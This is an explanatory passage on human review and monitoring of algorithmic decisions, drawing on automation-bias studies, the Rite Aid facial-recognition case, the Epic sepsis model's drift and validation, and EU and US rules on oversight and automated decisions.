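Reviewing fewer cases gives the best result here, provided the program's probabilities are good enough to pick out the right ones. It also costs much less. Suppose each error the reviewer catches saves the lender £1,000, and each correct decision she wrongly overturns costs it £250. Reviewing everything saves £15,250 and costs £40,000, while reviewing the 200 cases saves £15,200 and costs £8,000.

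The calculation treats c and w as fixed. In practice, they depend on the reviewer's past experience with the program and on whether she sees its answer before forming her own.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a program's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested it on 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

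| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The supposed program judged 28 of the 40 images correctly, or 70%. If the averages in the table hold for those 40, the very experienced radiologists judged 71% of them correctly and the inexperienced ones 62%. Review by the very experienced radiologists therefore added almost nothing, and review by the inexperienced ones made the results worse.

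The researchers did not test the radiologists without suggestions, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, so nobody knows how many of the 12 images they would have rated correctly on their own. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

However, reviewers could become less vigilant as a program's errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

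In another mammography study, ten readers from British breast screening examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI failed to mark fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, eye-tracking showed that they looked at those cancers less often and for less time. They apparently took the missing mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

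Experience seems to help more with false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI. Each group had only three readers, so the contrast may be less clear than it looks.

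Doctors make similar mistakes with language models. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 84.9% and 90.5% for the other doctors.

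About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The course clearly didn't protect them completely. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because there was no untrained group for comparison.

People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. A second doctor who sees the first doctor's opinion may therefore be no more independent than one who sees a program's.

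### Ignoring good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a program's advice even though it is better than one's own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated it in 2015 by letting people bet on either a forecasting program or a human forecaster. People who had watched the program make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to accept an imperfect program if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

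Dietvorst's results may differ from those of the mammography experiment partly because his participants had seen the program make mistakes, while the radiologists were first shown ten correct suggestions.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 in addition to their normal reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors gained so little from it because they wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

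Radiologists can also give a program too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) showed professional radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays and found no improvement on average. The radiologists trusted their own reading too much compared with the AI's. They also treated the two as separate pieces of evidence, although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and co-authors conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either the program or a radiologist, not both.

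The merchants at the car-parts retailer, whose overrides lowered profit on established products, may have made the same mistake.

### When the combination wins

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks such as writing showed gains. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

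| Task | People alone | Program alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who know something about birds can tell when the program's answer is silly, so they use the program where it helps. When judging hotel reviews, people do little better than chance, and they have no good way to tell which of the program's answers to reject.

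Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from this research that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. That doesn't follow, because Vaccaro and co-authors compare each combination of person and program with whichever of the two does better alone. A better program therefore raises the standard that the combination has to meet. In the hotel example, people with the program did much better than people without it, though they would have done better still by accepting all of its verdicts.

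What human review adds also depends on how easily a person can check the output. During a colonoscopy, a program draws a box around a possible growth and the doctor looks at it. In one trial with 685 patients, this raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a proposed diagnosis, however, takes about as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this difference as a reason why AI helped in colonoscopy and not in Goh's trial, but notes that nobody has tested it directly. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a program more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that showing the program's reasons doesn't reliably prevent this, and sometimes makes people trust wrong answers more.

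A more promising way to help reviewers is to flag the cases they should doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The lights may work less well in practice, because there was no reason to expect the other models to share errors that researchers had planted, while several models may make the same real error.

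Most of these experiments used invented stakes or selected cases, and people can behave differently in a clinic. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real consultations, researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. They did barely better than chance, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the assessment. The result doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment.

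### Skill after months with a program

A reviewer who relies on a program for months may become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for some of their colonoscopies. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

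The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 doctors. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a type of growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News.

Nobody assigned doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, so the mix of patients, the workload or something else may also have changed over those months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts.

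A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
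|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' rise from 31.9% to 36.3% largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps less often afterwards, and three found them more often.

The two studies are consistent with each other. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it for others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their result for the experienced doctors is also too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

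Even if the Polish figure is right, clinics that use AI could still find more growths overall. In two randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If a clinic's rate falls by 6 points when the program is off and rises by 9 when it is on, its overall rate goes up as long as it uses the program in more than 40% of examinations. But the experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing from the program, so a clinic staffed by such doctors would have no gain to offset any loss.

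A loss of skill would lower c, the share of errors that reviewers catch, just as the organisation came to rely on review. The people who take over when a program fails would also be less able than they were when the organisation bought the program.

### Rite Aid's alerts

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The US Federal Trade Commission described the system in a complaint in December 2023. Software compared customers' faces with a database of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When it found a match, it alerted staff, who might then follow the customer, tell them to leave or call the police.

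The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff accused innocent customers in front of their families and searched an 11-year-old girl. Over five days, one photograph in the database led to more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country, though the person in it can't have visited them all. An employee in one shop could not have noticed the pattern.

At Rite Aid, the program affected customers only through employees, but their job was to act on its alerts. According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not properly warn its staff that matches could be false. It later adopted software that let staff report bad matches, but did not make sure anyone did.

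An employee who acts on every alert catches no errors, so c is zero no matter how many employees the company has. An insurer's doctor who signs denials without opening the files also catches none. To review a decision, a person has to ask whether it is right, be able to find out, and be free to act on the answer.

Rite Aid disputed the FTC's allegations and said the system was a pilot in a limited number of shops. It settled the case and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

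### For and against required oversight

Many laws and company policies require a person to oversee a program's decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, argued that such rules can do harm. He starts from evidence that people are bad at this oversight. The rules still make a flawed program look safe, so a government agency can adopt it without having to defend it. When the program harms somebody, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

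Green argues that before an agency uses a program, it should have to show that the program suits the decision and that the planned human review works. Kandikatla and Radeljić summarise this as a move from human to institutional oversight. They also cite a warning that a doctor working with an opaque program may become a "moral crumple zone", the part of the system that absorbs the blame.

The evidence only partly supports Green's starting point. Radiologists and doctors do miss a program's errors, but the bird experiment and the traffic-light trial show that people can do better under the right conditions. His claim that the rules encourage agencies to adopt bad programs is harder to test, because some agencies would have adopted them anyway. Asking for evidence that a review works makes sense even if he is wrong about this.

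Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop" and call its misuse "humanwashing", after greenwashing. The phrase fits a remotely controlled robot, where information flows from the sensors to a person and instructions flow back to the motors. A lending or diagnostic program has no such return path. The phrase is also ambiguous, since a colleague who is "kept in the loop" receives information but usually does nothing about it. A supplier can therefore truthfully describe someone who only gets a notification as "in the loop".

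The paper suggests asking what effect the person is supposed to have and what evidence there is for it. This is a good test, and Rite Aid's system would have failed it. But the paper is an argument about language and doesn't measure how often companies use the phrase to mislead. Replacing the phrase wouldn't by itself improve anyone's review.

Supporters of required oversight can reply that reducing errors is only one of its purposes. Someone a program has turned down may also want to present facts the program never had, hear an explanation and know who is responsible, none of which an error rate measures. A woman who is refused a loan because her file includes another person's debt needs somebody who can listen to her and correct it, even if the program is right about nearly everyone else.

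That is a good argument for appeals, but a weaker one for having a person approve every case. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions with 50 errors, spending three minutes on each decision takes 50 hours and leaves 49 errors. If instead 50 people appeal, 20 of them with good reason, a reviewer who spends an hour on each appeal also works 50 hours. If she catches 90% of the errors in those cases and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions, about 33 errors remain.

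Appeals also miss errors. Many people never appeal, as the refused nursing stays in Medicare Advantage showed, and those who do may not be the ones with the most to lose. Nobody appeals when a lender approves a loan it should have refused, or when a patient with a tumour is told their scan is clear, so organisations have to look for these errors themselves.

Naming a reviewer on a form is also not enough to establish accountability. If she has three minutes per case and a target for how many to finish, the manager who set the target is more responsible for the errors she misses than she is.

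### Conditions that can be tested

An organisation that relies on review can check whether it has met five conditions.

1. Time. Reviewers need long enough to read the evidence. Logs show how long they spend, and the organisation can vary the caseload to see when they start to miss errors.
2. Independent information. A reviewer who sees only what the program saw, with its answer on top, has little to add. She could examine the file and record her own view first. To test whether the program's answer sways her, the organisation can hide it in a random share of cases.
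3. Authority. Kandikatla and Radeljić argue that reviewers must be free to challenge a program's output. Records can show whether their changes take effect, and whether those who disagree most often get worse appraisals.
4. Feedback. Reviewers should learn how the decisions they changed turned out. If the feedback works, c should rise or w should fall over the following months. Where the outcome stays hidden, as with refused loans, a second reviewer's independent opinion is the best substitute.
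5. Planted errors. The organisation inserts cases whose correct answer it already knows, some with a wrong decision attached, and counts how many the reviewers correct.

Airports already add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, to keep security staff alert and measure how many they spot. Planting errors in this way gives a direct estimate of c, and planting cases with correct decisions gives one of w. Agreement rates can't provide either estimate. Doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that Utah's prescribing program recommended, but this may be because the program was good or because the doctors were too trusting.

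The test needs a fair number of cases. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be from about 19% to 64%. If she catches 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 30–50%. The planted errors also have to resemble the program's real ones, and the organisation must stop them before they reach a patient or customer. Since people notice common errors more easily than rare ones, planting many of them may make reviewers more vigilant. This is useful, but the organisation can't expect the same results if it stops planting errors.

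Once the organisation has estimated c, w and the program's error rate, e, it can apply the formula. If c/w is below (1 − e)/e, routine review adds more errors than it removes, and reviewers would do more good working on the riskiest cases and on appeals.

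## Monitoring after deployment

A measured error rate goes out of date. A program that erred in 5% of cases when a lender bought it may err in 8% two years later, even if nobody has altered it. The cause is drift, a change in the cases or their surroundings that makes a fitted model less accurate over time.

### What can change

The people a program makes decisions about may change after it is deployed. A lender that starts advertising to students gets applicants unlike those its program learned from. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes nine hospitals that used the same program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, so its warnings could become less reliable if a hospital opened a cancer ward.

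The equipment may change too. A clinic that replaces its retinal camera gives its eye-testing program photographs with different colours and sharpness.

The program can also change how people behave. If a bank blocks foreign payments above £500, thieves will soon try payments of £490. A sepsis alert may lead a doctor to order antibiotics, and the order then enters the record that the program uses to calculate its next score.

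The supplier may also replace the model, as with the newer version of the mammography program Transpara.

### Changed inputs and changed outcomes

Drift can affect the inputs or the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Suppose a program estimates a 20% chance of sepsis for patients with a fever and a fast pulse, and a 2% chance for everybody else.

| 1,000 patients | With fever and fast pulse | Others | Sepsis cases predicted | Actual cases |
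|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 100 | 900 | 38 | 38 |
| Inputs change | 300 | 700 | 74 | 74 |
| Relation changes | 100 | 900 | 38 | 23 |

In the second row, the hospital has more feverish patients, but the forecasts are still right. In the third, a new virus causes most of the fevers, and only 5% of feverish patients have sepsis. The hospital can detect the rise in feverish patients the same day by counting them. The change in what causes the fevers doesn't show up in the inputs, so the hospital can't detect it until it knows who had sepsis.

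A change in inputs can still cause problems. The program now raises three times as many alerts, and its forecasts for these patients may be poor if its training data included few like them.

Covid-19 probably brought both kinds of change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, the program in the nine-hospital study. Between three weeks before each health system's first Covid case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. If the hospitals had only sent home people who never triggered alerts, the share would have reached about 14%, so the remaining patients must also have triggered more alerts. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the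 relation also changed.

The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells health-record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. It released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

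Epic reported an AUROC (a measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

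The model raised alerts for 6,971 hospital stays, or 18%, and about 12% of those alerts were correct. It found 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. Doctors had given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the cases it found, so the hospital would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each patient the model might have helped.

Some reports confused these measures. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reported that the model identified people at risk "just 63 percent of the time". An AUROC of 0.63 means that, 63% of the time, a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

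The disagreement with Epic was partly about how to define sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

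Epic replied that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients, that the study had skipped the fine-tuning a hospital should do first, and that the alert threshold was too low. The first point is fair but leaves out the 38 alerts. The third is weak, because the AUROC covers every possible threshold. The hospital's threshold of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). The second point is harder to dismiss, since a model can do better after a hospital adjusts it to its own patients.

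Kamran and colleagues then asked whether the model warned doctors of anything they didn't already know. In 77,582 stays at the same hospital, its AUROC was 0.87 if they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 if they stopped when the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 if they stopped at the first sign that doctors suspected it, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In 85% of the sepsis cases, that sign came before the patient met the criteria. The model had less information at that stage, which may explain part of the fall, but predictions no better than chance can't give doctors a useful early warning.

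Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and each hospital can fit it to its own records. It also relies on Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

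| Version | Source of the figure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First | Epic | 0.76–0.83 |
| First | Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 |
| First | Michigan, 2024, before signs of treatment | 0.47 |
| First | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.82–0.92 |

The second version was better at every site and kept an AUROC of at least 0.80 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. It still raised 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Performance also varied between sites. To find 60% of cases, the hospital in Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients.

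These results leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### When a treated patient looks like a false alarm

If a program correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors prevent it, the records show an alert but no deterioration. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The program flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100, and treatment prevents deterioration in half of those 80.

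| | If nobody acts on the alerts | If doctors treat the flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 80 | 120 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, did not deteriorate | 820 | 820 |
| Apparent precision | 50% | 25% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The program is equally accurate in both columns. If the treatment always worked, the program's apparent precision and sensitivity would both be zero. A hospital that trusted these figures would switch off a program that was saving patients.

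The bias can also make an alert look more accurate than it is. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria that Wong and colleagues used in 2026, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help the patient meet the criteria for sepsis, and the alert is then counted as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the four health systems introduced the second version, which suggests that this effect was small there.

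*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) discusses several remedies. A hospital can hide the alerts for a random sample of patients and track their outcomes. This gives an accurate answer, but it may deny those patients care that everyone else gets. A bank can more easily let a few small suspicious payments through, much as a lender can approve some applicants at random to deal with selective labels.

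Ansari and colleagues propose adding back the cases that treatment prevented. In the example, the corrected precision is

40/160 + 40/160 = 50%,

where the second 40 is the number of prevented cases. The hospital has to estimate that number from what it knows about the treatment. If it wrongly estimates 60, the precision comes out at 62.5%. The method worked well in simulations, but it applies only to programs that make one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

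### Shared failure

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model. When many institutions use one supplier's program, it can make the same mistake about a person at each of them.

Suppose 1,000 people who would all repay a loan each apply to five lenders, and every lender wrongly refuses 10% of them.

| | Lenders err independently | Lenders share a model and cut-off |
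|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 500 | 500 |
| People refused at least once | About 410 | 100 |
| People refused by all five | Almost certainly none | 100 |

If five lenders each have a 10% chance of wrongly refusing an applicant, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five wrongly refuse the same person is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. That chance rises to one in ten if they share a model. Each lender has the same 10% error rate in both cases, so its own monitoring can't reveal the problem. A regulator would have to follow the same applicants across several lenders to detect it.

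Human errors aren't fully independent either, since loan officers read the same credit files and doctors learn from the same textbooks. But one officer may notice that a missed payment was a bank's mistake when four others don't. Lenders that share a model can recover some of this variety by fitting the model to their own customers or using different cut-offs.

One advantage of a shared model is that a fault found at one hospital serves as a warning to all the others, though they may be slow to act on it. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first version in August 2025, four years after the critical study from Michigan.

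### A monitoring cycle

The lender in the earlier examples could start by logging every decision, with the inputs, the forecast, the action, any override and the model version. Without the version, the lender couldn't tell whether a rise in defaults began with an update.

The lender then collects outcomes, including for a random sample of the cases that nobody reviewed. Defaults take months to appear, so it also tracks missed first instalments. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends the same approach in medicine, such as checking a program's predictions of 30-day survival against survival to day five. The early outcome can be misleading if its link to the later one changes.

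Next, the lender compares forecast and actual defaults within each group of borrowers. Suppose it made 1,000 loans with a forecast default rate of 7%, and 80 borrowers defaulted instead of the expected 70. The difference could easily be chance. But if 24 of the 80 were among 150 self-employed borrowers, where the forecast implied 10 or 11, the program almost certainly underestimates that group's risk. The lender shouldn't react to every difference, because if it checks 20 groups and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect one false alarm each time it checks them all.

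The lender should also set an alarm level in advance, so that nobody can dismiss a bad month afterwards. With 1,000 loans a month and a true default rate of 7%, the monthly number of defaults averages 70, with a standard deviation of about 8.

| Alarm level | False alarms if the rate stays at 7% | Chance of an alarm each month if the rate rises to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 87 defaults | About one every three or four years | 65% |
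| 95 defaults | Less than one in 40 years | 31% |

The lower level seems better here, because an unnecessary investigation costs less than months of bad loans. Even so, if defaults take six months to appear, the lender will have made 6,000 loans at the higher default rate before the first alarm can sound, and those loans will lead to about 120 extra defaults.

When the alarm sounds, the lender can reduce the program's autonomy in steps. It might first send all self-employed applicants to an officer, then lower the limit for automatic approval from 10% to 5%, and stop automatic decisions only if the problem continues. A kill switch would stop automatic decisions at once, but someone would still have to process new applications.

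### Returning the work to people

Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts because its doctors and nurses had never stopped diagnosing sepsis themselves. The lender could not pause its program as easily, because it gets 1,000 applications a day and its eight officers can each review only 30. It would need 34 officers to decide every application without the program.

Those officers would also have to be good at the work. If they have seen only borderline cases for years, they may be slow with ordinary ones, and the colonoscopy studies suggest that people can lose skill when they rely on a program. A lender can keep its officers in practice by giving them a random share of all applications. It can also plan to take fewer applications during a failure, or to return to an older version of the model that it has kept and tested.

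Hospitals can come to depend on a program too. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the ideal test would have run both versions of Epic's model silently, without alerting staff, but that this wasn't feasible because the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care.

### Who controls an update

In the United States, the FDA and the bank regulators deal with changes to a model in very different ways.

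A company that sells an AI medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the FDA. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. For example, the maker of an eye-testing program might plan to refit it for a new camera, promise to release the update only if sensitivity stays above 85% on a fixed set of photographs, and assess whether results on the old camera could get worse. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The plan covers only changes the company makes to the model, so the model's performance can still shift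 if the patients change.

Bank regulators leave most of the monitoring of models to the banks. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, meaning the losses a bank can suffer from relying on its models. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes three parts of validation. The bank checks whether the model's design makes sense, compares its outputs with what happened, and keeps monitoring it as customers, products and markets change. Independent experts with enough influence to force changes should challenge the model throughout.

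The guidance covers two problems that the sepsis model illustrates. Banks should check and monitor models they buy, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. Hospitals, by contrast, commonly install sepsis programs without testing them on their own patients. Banks should also consider what happens if several of their models rely on the same data or assumptions and fail together. The guidance does not cover failures shared between banks, such as when five banks refuse the same applicant.

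The guidance is not binding. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, examiners won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no fixed interval for rechecking a model. This flexibility spares small banks unnecessary paperwork, but it also lets a bank postpone checks that might show a profitable model has stopped working.

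The 2026 revision of the regulators' guidance for banks excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The 2011 version had covered them only implicitly, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026). The guidance now applies to a large bank's gradient-boosting model for loans, but not to an AI agent that decides the same loans. This is despite the fact that a supplier's update or a new instruction can quickly change how the agent behaves. The regulators tell banks to choose suitable controls for such systems themselves. In April 2026 they said they would soon ask the public for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents.

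## Rights, duties and liability

If a program wrongly refuses a woman a loan, she needs somebody to reconsider her application. But if a program misses a man's eye disease and he loses his sight, reconsidering the diagnosis won't restore it, and he needs compensation. Data-protection and AI laws deal mainly with mistakes that can still be corrected, and liability law deals mainly with harm that can only be compensated.

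### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. It covers the automatic refusal of an online loan application, but not a program's order for 80 shirts, because that isn't a decision about a person.

An organisation may make such a decision in only three situations:

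- it needs the decision to enter into or carry out a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights
- the person has given explicit consent.

Even when an exception applies, the person must be able to get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This review happens only on request, after the decision has taken effect. A lender relying on an exception can therefore go on refusing people within a minute, as long as an officer will reconsider when they ask.

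The rule is stricter for health data, where a contract is not enough. A European clinic that lets an eye-testing program clear patients by itself would probably need the patients' explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Legal scholars used to disagree about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a ban or only a right that people have to invoke (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022, *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*). The difference matters because people who don't know that a program refused them can't invoke the right. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in 2023 by calling Article 22 a prohibition in principle.

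### When a score is the decision

That ruling, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A woman known as OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

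If the court had accepted that SCHUFA had decided nothing, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the lender could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges avoided this gap by treating the score itself as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

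A bank therefore can't take a score outside Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusals. However, the court gave no figure for "strongly". If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, it clearly relies on the score. If its officers read the files and approve 40 of every 100, the credit bureau has a good argument that the officers decide. The same score could then count as a decision at one bank but not at another.

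A lender that calculates its own scores is in a different position, because only one organisation is involved. The main issue is then whether the loan officer really takes part in the decision. European data-protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that the officer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that token involvement isn't enough.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text that EU governments were discussing in early 2026 appeared to drop the change.

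### What the company has to explain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets her understand which of her data Dun & Bradstreet used and how, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. The judges suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result.

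This would have helped the refused applicant in the lending example, whose letter only ranked her debts above her new job. If the lender had also told her that a change in either would have sent her application to an officer, she would have known that an error in either was worth contesting.

The explanation must describe the procedure the company actually used. If the company shows the customer a different profile from the one it based the refusal on, the company must explain the difference, according to a summary on Mondaq. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't create a general exception for trade secrets.

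### Human oversight under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, developers and users of "high-risk" systems have duties before anybody complains. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
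- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

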